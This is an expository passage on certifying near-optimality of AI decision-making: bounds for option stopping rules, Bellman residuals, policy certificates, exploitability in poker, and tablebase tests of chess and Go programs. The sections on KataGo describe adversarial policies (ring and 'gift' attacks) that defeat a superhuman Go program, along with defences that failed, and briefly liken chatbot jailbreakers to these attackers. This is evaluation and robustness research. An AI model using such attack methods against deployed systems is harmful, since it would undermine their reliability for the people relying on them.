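Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen (2018), in *Deep optimal stopping*, used neural networks to find stopping rules for much larger problems. One of their examples is an option that lets its owner buy the most expensive of several shares for 100, on any of ten dates over three years. They worked backwards from the last date, training the networks to decide whether to exercise the option on each one.

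They then estimated the rule's value on 4,096,000 new simulated price paths, which avoids the selection problem. For the upper bound, they simulated another 1,024 paths, with 16,384 possible continuations from each date to estimate the charges. Errors in these estimates don't invalidate the bound if they average zero. The results below are for shares that all start at a price of 100.

| Shares | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | 95% interval for the optimum |
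|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.895 | 13.903 | 13.880 to 13.910 |
| 5 | 26.156 | 26.162 | 26.138 to 26.174 |
| 20 | 51.571 | 51.765 | 51.549 to 51.803 |
| 100 | 83.380 | 83.787 | 83.357 to 83.862 |
| 500 | 116.235 | 116.616 | 116.210 to 116.685 |

For two shares, an older method that needs no learning gives 13.902, which lies inside the interval. For 500 shares, the interval's width is about 0.4% of the option's price. Training and computing both bounds took about 21 minutes on one graphics card. The 95% confidence level is approximate, as is usual for bounds estimated from samples.

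Sampling error can make the lower estimate exceed the upper one. For two shares that start at 110, the lower estimate was 21.353 and the upper estimate was 21.346. The 95% interval allows for this error.

Later papers extend this work. *Solving high-dimensional optimal stopping problems using deep learning* (2019) also tests options on up to 500 shares. *A deep primal-dual BSDE method for optimal stopping problems* (2024) calculates upper and lower bounds for options with 100 exercise dates. For options on five shares, its lower bounds are slightly higher than those of an earlier method, so its stopping rules are probably slightly better.

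The same approach works for problems with more choices than stopping or waiting. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses it in reinforcement learning, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) uses it in programs that search through possible sequences of actions. For each simulated future, the program must find the best sequence of actions after subtracting the penalty for knowing that future, which may itself be hard. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) extends the approach to games, where exploitability measures the distance from optimal play.

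### The Bellman residual

The Bellman residual, which Singh and Yee offered as a substitute for a value network's unknown error, provides another certificate. It checks whether the network's scores are consistent with each other. In a state s, it is the difference between the network's score and the best result of looking one step ahead:

residual(s) = V̂(s) − maxₐ E[r + γV̂(s′)],

where V̂ is the network's score, a is an action, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state.

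Suppose the residual is at most ρ in size in every state, and let D be the network's largest error as an estimate of optimal value. Looking one step ahead multiplies that error by at most γ, so D ≤ ρ + γD, and therefore

D ≤ ρ / (1 − γ).

By the same argument, the score is within ρ/(1 − γ) of the greedy policy's true value, so the policy's optimality gap is at most 2ρ/(1 − γ).

In the earlier example of two rooms, where γ was 0.99, the network scored room A at 100.5, while looking one step ahead gives 99.515. The residual is 0.985 in room A and much smaller in room B, so the bound on the network's error is 98.5, although its scores were only 0.5 away from the optimal values. The bound on the gap is 197, on a scale that ends at 100. The greedy policy lost 98 points, so a bound below 98 would have been wrong, but 197 is too large to be useful.

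The bound depends on the largest residual over all states, and most tasks have far too many states to check. Developers can easily calculate the average residual on a sample, but *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why this average is a poor substitute. The paper studies networks that estimate the value of a fixed policy, so its residual uses that policy's actions instead of the best ones.

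Errors in the same direction largely cancel in the residual. If γ is 0.99 and every score is 100 points too high, the left side is 100 too high and the right side is 99 too high, so the residual is only 1. Random errors of plus or minus 1 give the same average residual, although these scores are a hundred times more accurate.

Missing data can hide an error completely. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every state is worth 0, and the data contain only a step from state A to state B. If the network scores A at 99 and B at 100, the residual at A is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The data would reveal the mistake only if they also showed what happens after B.

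Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robot tasks. They compared networks trained to minimise the residual directly with networks trained by fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits scores to one-step predictions from an older copy of the network. The table gives results for data collected by a policy with a lot of random noise, with value error shown as a fraction of the average true value.

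| Task | Training method | Mean squared residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Minimise residual | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | Minimise residual | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the Humanoid task, the more accurate network's mean squared residual is almost 7,000 times the less accurate one's. The average residual is more informative when the data come from the policy being evaluated. In that case it limits the average value error, and residual and error were strongly correlated among networks trained by the same method. But even with perfect sampling and γ = 0.99, an average absolute residual of 1 allows an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The residual also concerns the value of only one policy, and gives no upper bound on what a different policy could achieve.

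### Policy certificates

The policy certificates of Dann and colleagues don't require a model of the task in advance. The learning program builds one from experience and tracks how uncertain that model is.

Suppose a clinic has two treatments. Treatment A has a cure rate between 66% and 74%, and treatment B, which few patients have had, has a cure rate between 40% and 80%. The program chooses B because its upper limit is higher. The better treatment's cure rate is at most 80%, and B's may be as low as 40%, so the certificate for the next patient guarantees only that B's cure rate is within 40 percentage points of the better treatment's. A doctor may reasonably refuse to give B. If further trials narrow B's range to between 58% and 64%, the program switches to A, and the certificate falls to 74 − 66 = 8 points.

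When there are several decisions in a row, the program calculates both limits backwards from the last step. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to the upper limit and subtracts one from the lower limit. This allowance is large for actions the program has rarely tried. The certificate is the difference between the two limits at the start. All the certificates the program ever issues are valid together with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

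Besides a finite number of states and actions, the proof for the basic version assumes a fixed number of steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and rules that don't change between rounds. Under these conditions, the number of rounds with a certificate larger than ε grows roughly as

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. For 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, the two terms are 40,000 and 1 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. A game like chess has far too many positions for this method.

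In a simulation of that size, Dann and colleagues tested the version that uses information about each patient or customer. They ran 4 million rounds and changed the mix of cases halfway through. The policy suddenly became worse, and the certificates rose at the same time. The correlation between the certificates and the true gaps was 0.94, so a user could have noticed the drop without knowing the optimum. But the correlation doesn't show that the certificates were tight, because certificates ten times as large as the gaps could have the same correlation.

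### A record and a proven limit

In some mathematical problems, anyone can measure a solution's value exactly, but nobody can show that it is close to the best. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton gave this answer in 1694, but, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026), the first complete proof came centuries later.

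In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the previous record was 592. Anyone can check the new arrangement by calculating the distances between about 175,000 pairs of spheres, so the lower bound is certain.

The best proven upper bound at the time was 868, so the record of 593 is certified to be at least 68% of the optimum. The new record reduced the possible gap from 276 spheres to 275. The true kissing number may be 593, but nobody has proved it. The researchers say they had no way to use AlphaEvolve to find strong upper bounds.

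*High accuracy semidefinite programming bounds for kissing numbers* (2009) computes such upper bounds using another relaxation, a method by Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin. The method works with conditions that every valid arrangement of spheres must meet, rather than searching for an arrangement. A computer finds the largest number of spheres compatible with those conditions. No real arrangement can exceed that number, though it's possible that none reaches it.

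Failure to beat a record is weak evidence that the record is optimal. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports that its open-source system, which is similar to AlphaEvolve, easily matched the record of 840 spheres in 12 dimensions but failed to beat it. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) cites two papers from 2026 on an arrangement of 841.

### What an upper bound requires

The upper bounds for options depend on knowing how prices move. If the coin in the coin-toss example actually lands on tails 60% of the time, the option is worth £18.43, but someone who assumes a fair coin would still calculate an interval from £15 to £15.25. The proof fails because the charges are no longer fair. Becker and colleagues' intervals have the same limitation, because they describe the best stopping rule in a standard model of share prices, and real prices may behave differently. The AI Clinician's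 optimum was similarly limited to its fitted model.

Policy certificates do not require a known model, but the program has to gather enough experience under fixed rules. In medicine, gathering that experience may mean giving many patients a worse treatment.

All these methods also need a reward that measures true value. If a chatbot's reward is the score from a reward model, an upper bound limits the score any reply could get. A reply within 1% of that limit may still be poor, because the certificate covers only the score.

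When performance is measured by survival rate or accuracy, the task itself provides a useful upper bound, because neither can exceed 100%. A language-model judge's top mark of 10, however, is only the end of its scale, and two essays that both deserve a 10 can differ greatly in quality.

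## Exploitability as a measure of distance from optimal play

In games with an opponent, researchers can sometimes measure how far a strategy is from optimal without knowing the optimal strategy. They do this by finding the opponent that does best against the strategy they are measuring.

The method applies to two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a policy for such a game and may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs with a weak hand one time in five. A strategy's average result depends on the opponent, so we have to choose an opponent before we can define its true value. Game theorists usually choose one who plays a best response, which is the strategy that does best against the given strategy. The true value of a strategy is its average result against a best response.

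Suppose someone plays rock-paper-scissors for £1 a round and chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so they gain 25p a round on average. Always playing rock would gain nothing on average, and always playing scissors would lose 25p. Mixing the three can't do better than always playing paper, so always playing paper is a best response, and the 50/25/25 strategy has a true value of −25p.

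A player who chooses each option a third of the time averages zero against everyone. Nobody can guarantee more, because the opponent could play the same way, so the optimum is zero. Exploitability is the optimum minus the strategy's true value, which is 25p for the 50/25/25 strategy and zero for the even one. It is the optimality gap when a strategy is judged by its average result against its worst opponent. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means that both strategies have zero exploitability.

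### Removing the unknown optimum

In poker, nobody knows the optimum in advance. Let v(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y, and let v* be the most that the first player can guarantee. Then

min over y′ of v(x, y′) ≤ v* ≤ max over x′ of v(x′, y).

The left side is what x earns against a best response, so the first player can guarantee that much. The right side is the most the first player can win against y, so the first player can't guarantee more. These are the bounds L and U that a certificate needs.

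The exploitability of x is v* minus the left side, and the exploitability of y is the right side minus v*, so v* cancels when we add them. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues use this in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) to compute the exploitability of a pair of strategies without knowing what the game is worth. For example, if both rock-paper-scissors players use the 50/25/25 strategy, the bounds are −25p and 25p, and the average exploitability is half the distance between them, or 25p.

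Finding a best response is much easier than finding an optimal strategy because one player's behaviour is fixed. The other player then faces an ordinary planning problem, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the end of the game if the game is small enough. This works no matter how the strategy being tested was produced.

The upper bound is easy to establish here, unlike in most certification problems. If the players take turns in each seat, no strategy can guarantee better than an even result, because the opponent could use it too. The hard part is finding a lower bound on a given strategy's true value, because that bound has to hold against every possible opponent.

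### Cepheus

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had computed a nearly unexploitable strategy for it, called Cepheus. The game has about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states, but many look the same to a player who can't see the opponent's cards, which leaves 3.19 × 10¹⁴ different decision points.

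The team used a variant of counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays against itself many times. At each decision point, it keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. These totals are called regrets, but they concern single actions and are not optimality gaps. The program then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the totals are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −4 for folding, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. The average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

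The variant, CFR+, resets every negative total to zero. If folding turns out to be the better choice in the next round, the program starts folding again at once, whereas the older method would first have to make up the −4. CFR+ also goes through the entire game in each round instead of a sample of it. The run took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 200 computers and used about 900 years of processor time.

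In theory, the average strategy is the one to keep, but the team kept the final strategy because they had observed that its exploitability also tends to fall towards zero. They did not need to prove this, because they could compute an exact best response to that strategy. Researchers had long thought this calculation impossible for a game of this size, until a faster technique appeared in 2011. The team checked their implementation on small games and on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate independently.

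Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. As dealer, it wins at least 87.7 thousandths per hand on average against any opponent, and it limits any dealer to at most 89.7 when it plays the other seat. If both players play optimally, the dealer's average winnings therefore lie between those numbers, so being dealer is an advantage, as players had always believed.

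Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game but not every position that could arise. "Essentially" refers to a threshold based on a human lifetime. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck can shift the lifetime average by

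1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

in an unlucky case that arises one time in 20. An exploitability below about one thousandth is therefore too small for that person to detect reliably, even with perfect play against Cepheus. The loss is still real. Over the whole lifetime, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, and a computer could play enough hands to notice.

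### What match results hide

Poker programs had been improving for years before Cepheus, and the best ones beat each other by tiny margins. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared the exploitability of several older programs with their average losses to Cepheus. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
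|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Polaris 2008 narrowly won a match against professional players, yet a best response would have beaten it by 235. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than any earlier program in the table, but it was the most exploitable of all. Its developers had solved a detailed version of the game in separate pieces, which improved ordinary play but did not limit how much a best response could win.

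A narrow loss to a nearly optimal player such as Cepheus is poor evidence of near-optimal play, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move with equal probability breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

### Approximate best responses

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in the version used for competitions. An exact best response can't be computed for a game this large, so researchers look for a good opponent instead. If they find one that wins 300 per hand against the strategy, the strategy's exploitability is at least 300, because a best response does at least as well. If the opponent they find wins nothing, the exploitability could still be any amount. An approximate best response can therefore show that a strategy is far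 from optimal, but not that it is close to optimal.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used a simple opponent called local best response, which has access to the strategy of the program it plays against. After each of the program's bets, it calculates how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then picks the action that would win most if either the program folded at once or both players stopped raising for the rest of the hand. This assumption is crude, but the resulting play is legal poker, so the opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

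Tests of four poker programs found, with 97.5% confidence, that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. Two of the programs were University of Alberta entries from earlier competitions, and the other two came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other, but these margins didn't measure how far the programs were from optimal play.

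The same experiments show that a weak opponent can make a program look much less exploitable than it is. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, it won 619 from Hyperborean 2013, which would make Hyperborean look safer than always folding. When it avoided premature bets by only checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, and used the same bet sizes after that, it won 5,062.

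Results varied even more for another program, which distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When limited to those bet sizes, local best response lost 536 to it, while an exact best response won 90. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. Someone who had run only the first test could have concluded that the program was very strong.

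### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on poker knowledge. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns, with the help of search, to beat one fixed opponent. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, they could compare it with an exact calculation, and it found between 86% and 97% of the exploitability. (The exact calculation for Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds and the learned one 150 seconds, so nobody would use the learned method where the exact one is possible.)

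The share of a player's exploitability that the learned method finds depends heavily on the player. In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, the learned method found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned method found only 69%, while local best response found 99% because its assumption about the rest of the hand was exactly right for that player.

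Timbers and colleagues tested the learned method in chess on their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The attacker learned to beat an early version of the program, but not versions with at least twice as much training. The researchers suspected that the attacker never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program was still far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the stronger settings of the standard program Stockfish. A developer who relied on the attacker alone would have missed weaknesses that ordinary opponents could have exposed.

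Researchers can guard against the most obvious search failures. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers against each strategy and reports the most successful, which gives the highest lower bound on exploitability. If even that attacker does worse against the strategy than the strategy does against itself, the paper treats the search as failed. This check catches some searches that were too short, but an attacker can pass it and still miss most of the exploitability.

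Researchers also measure exploitability exactly in small games, hoping that methods that do well there will do well in larger ones. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) takes this approach to compare several methods for refining a strategy during play, including the one used by Ataraxos, a superhuman program for the board game Stratego. One method is guaranteed not to make a strategy more exploitable, but only if the calculation runs until it converges. With limited time, it seemed to raise exploitability slightly. A certificate therefore has to apply to the strategy a program actually plays, since guarantees for an idealised version may not hold for it.

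### Adversaries that beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public, and it is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could query its network but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. However, one could dismiss these wins as a scoring technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

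The researchers added that rule and trained again. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The capture is real, and human players can easily see it coming. Visits per move measure how much KataGo searches, and at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million visits, where a move can take over an hour on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

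KataGo beats professionals and the attacker loses to amateurs, yet the attacker beats KataGo, so no single ranking by strength can describe all three results. The attacker's wins do, however, put a lower bound on KataGo's distance from optimal play. If the players split the colours evenly, a perfect player would win at least half of its games against any opponent. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the attacker, so under that condition the distance is at least 47 percentage points.

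For most of each lost game, KataGo's value network typically gave KataGo a better than 99% chance of winning, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The network had learned to predict results by training on games KataGo played against itself, and the attacker steered play into positions where those predictions were wrong.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer started some of the program's training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these, they alternated nine rounds of training between an attacker and a defender. For the second, they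 replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
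| Nine rounds of training | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use some form of ring. Humans find the variations about equally easy to handle, but a defence against one often failed against the next.

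Searching 65,536 visits per move cut the new ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo from 65% to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also found that the defences increased the compute needed for new attacks.

The nine-round defence shows why a failed attack is weak evidence. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The final-round attacker won 42%, even when the program searched 16 times as much. If the separately trained attacker had been the only one, the defence would have looked nearly successful.

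KataGo networks trained since May 2024 may be harder to beat. But showing that one is close to optimal would require an upper bound on what any attacker could win, and failed attacks don't provide one, however many there are.

Researchers still mostly report the strength of new programs through matches. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. The agent came first in ten successive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. This is good evidence that it is better than people, but these results don't measure how exploitable it is. KataGo's record against people was at least as good before researchers trained an attacker that beat it.

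### Are such opponents too rare to matter?

One could object that almost nobody plays like these attackers. Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability can be a strange measure of skill. A strong chess program that loses to one clever sequence of moves has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, though the first is better. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found the ring attack before they did. This weakness hardly matters to an amateur who uses KataGo to review club games.

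But rare opponents can become common once somebody finds a successful attack, so past opponents are a poor guide to future ones when people have a reason to look for weaknesses. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players then used the attack against several leading Go programs.

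Whether the objection succeeds depends on the claim. If a developer says that a program is near-optimal against anyone, one successful attacker, however unusual, refutes the claim. If the claim covers only ordinary opponents, exploitability is the wrong measure, and even zero exploitability wouldn't prove it. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, but against people who always play rock it earns £1 a round less than always playing paper. Certifying a program for a particular group of opponents requires an upper bound on what any strategy could earn against that group.

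Developers may also want a strategy that earns more from weak opponents without much risk. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response to one opponent can be highly exploitable if that opponent changes. For example, always playing paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but it loses £1 a round once they switch to scissors.

Another response is to measure how difficult a program is to attack. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring the training needed to find a successful attack, and Tseng and colleagues use the computation required as one of their definitions of robustness. Such measures distinguish the strong chess program from the one that resigns. They also matter for security, where an attack that needs more computation is less of a threat. But the least computation needed by any known attack is only an upper limit on the least that any possible attack would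 need, and it doesn't measure the optimality gap.

### More than two players

In games with three or more players, researchers can still calculate how much each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines exploitability as the average of these gains over all players. This average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium no longer guarantees any player a particular result.

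Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them £1. When all three show heads, or all three show tails, nobody can gain by changing alone, so both outcomes are equilibria with zero exploitability. A program trained in a group that always shows heads will always show heads too. If it then joins two players who always show tails, it loses £2 every round, although its exploitability was zero in its original group.

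This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against every opponent. With three players, two can also cooperate against the third. In the coin game, two players who agree on what to show can win an average of £1 a round from the third, even if the third chooses at random. A developer therefore has to decide whether true value means the result with particular partners, the result when the others cooperate against the program, or something else.

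Even close imitation of good play gives limited assurance that a program is hard to exploit. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies programs that learn by copying a group of expert players. If the copying error is small, the paper can bound the difference between the programs' results and the experts'. But how much a player could gain by deviating also depends on the game, because a tiny change in the others' behaviour can make a completely different response the best one.

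### Open-ended tasks

A chatbot usually has no opponent whose gain is its loss. If we defined its true value by how it does with the worst user, every policy would count as optimal. Some users ask for things that no chatbot can do, such as predicting the exact date of the next large earthquake, so all policies would have the same worst-case value. To avoid this, we would have to compare each answer with the best one possible for that request, but that optimum is unknown, and exploitability was supposed to let us measure performance without knowing it.

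We could instead turn the task into a two-player game, in which two chatbots answer the same question and a judge picks a winner. If they swap places, neither can guarantee more than a 50% win rate, so we know the upper bound without computing it, as in poker. But finding a best response would mean searching all the replies a model could give, and the payoff would depend on the judge's verdict, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won. If the judge prefers long answers, a chatbot with zero exploitability may only have learned to write answers at least as long as any opponent's.

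People who try to make a chatbot misbehave are like KataGo's attackers, and each success proves that the chatbot has a weakness. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in such open-ended applications than in Go, where an attacker can only make legal moves.

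## Testing game evaluators with and without perfect play

Premise 4 requires the tests that support an evaluator to carry over to the behaviour in question. Board games are a good place to examine this because computers have worked out perfect play for some positions but not others. Researchers can count a program's mistakes in the solved positions and then ask what they can infer about the unsolved ones.

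### Awari

Awari is an African board game in which two players move 48 stones around twelve pits and try to capture more than half of the stones. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, computed the result of perfect play for all 889 billion positions. Their method scores finished games first, then works backwards, using the scores of later positions to find the best move in earlier ones. The computation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that the game is a draw under perfect play.

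Romein and Bal then checked eight games between two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, from a computer tournament in 2000. Experts had expected both to play almost perfectly. Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captures than the player could have had. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Marvin lost an average of 0.27 stones per move and Softwari 0.25. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21, three stones short of a draw.

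Marvin won the match although it chose correct moves less often than Softwari, and it won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves. The published commentary on that game mistakenly recommended a move that loses a stone. It also described Softwari as at least two stones behind from an early stage, but Softwari drew level three times.

In 2000, both programs already had databases of perfect play for positions with up to 34 stones. Testing them on those positions would have found no mistakes, because the programs looked up the answers. All their mistakes came earlier in the game, where nobody could yet check their moves. Some were in the programs' libraries of prepared openings, as early as the third move.

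### Leela in simple chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but tablebases give the outcome under perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and a value for the position, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Leela can play the most probable move at once or use the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in simulations, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

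The researchers counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They counted a slow win the same as a fast one. They left out positions where every legal move leads to the same outcome, since no mistake is possible there. The table shows the number of mistakes by a weak network from early in training and by a strong one. Each side also has a king.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Strong network, 400 simulations |
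|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (three endgames) | 54,031 | 568 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

Training and search both greatly reduce mistakes. With 400 simulations, the strong network made no mistakes in three-piece positions and one mistake in about 34,000 queen-against-rook positions.

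*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the thesis behind that paper, extends the test to a five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen, using a sample of 830,716 positions. The next table compares the share of mistakes in this endgame with the average for six four-piece endgames.

| Search | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 simulations | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
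| 1,600 simulations | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The error rate with five pieces is about 8 times the rate with four when there is no search, 25 times with 400 simulations, and more than 60 times with 1,600. Part of this increase may come from Haque's choice of an endgame with long, difficult wins.

Haque also grouped the positions by how many moves the game would last under perfect play after a winning move, or after the wrong move in a drawn position. The network alone made more mistakes in groups that contained few positions, even when the win was short. Haque counted positions in the tablebase and left the training games for future work, so the study doesn't confirm the obvious explanation, that such positions seldom came up in training. With search, mistakes were no longer related to rarity. In the four-piece endgames, the remaining mistakes came in positions far from the end of the game.

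Searching longer occasionally replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, a drawing move with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again after that. The network's move probabilities mainly influence the early part of a search. As the search grows, the choice of move depends increasingly on the average value of the positions the search reaches, so the choice can be wrong if the network overrates many of them. The search recovers when it gets deep enough to find positions that the network scores correctly.

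### Two programs with the same rating

Stockfish, another leading chess program, has a much smaller network and normally relies on a faster and larger search. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, set both programs to the same playing strength and compared their moves without search. Over all the endgames tested, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela.

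The error rates behind these averages vary widely between endgames. In winning positions with rook against rook, Stockfish's error rate was 1.63% and Leela's was 0.23%. In winning positions with queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish's was 0.26% and Leela's was 1.14%. Someone who had tested only the first endgame would have expected Leela to do better in both.

Stockfish made few mistakes with queen and rook against a pawn. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of them, compared with 58% of the positions where Stockfish chose correctly. Human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn, so a program can make mistakes in positions that look easy to a person.

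The equal ratings are only a rough match, because a rating describes a program's usual play and the researchers had switched off the search. The settings matter, since Leela's network made 173 mistakes in 18,081 winning positions with a lone queen, an endgame in which Haque's strong network had made none. A developer therefore can't assume that a test of one version of a program applies to another version with the same name.

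### KataGo and an exact solver

Some late positions in Go split into small, separate areas because safe stones already settle the rest of the board. An exact solver can work out what each area is worth and combine the results to find the winning moves. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but often only one or two moves keep the win.

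The researchers created easier positions by letting the solver play some puzzles to the end and by removing parts of one large puzzle. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move.

| Positions | Number | Network alone | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| One puzzle with parts removed | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

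KataGo scores 73.6% or 99.7% depending on which positions are in the test. Many of the easier positions have between four and ten winning moves, so even a poorly chosen move has a fair chance of winning. A test consisting mainly of these positions would barely reveal KataGo's difficulty with the original puzzles.

The test result also depends on what counts as optimal. The solver ranks moves by how much they improve the position. In 345 of the positions from the cut-down puzzle, one improvement is clearly the largest. With 100 visits, KataGo kept the best possible result in all 345, but it found a move with the largest improvement in only 73.8%. This doesn't matter if only the result counts, but these positions cannot be used as evidence that KataGo has learned the relative value of moves.

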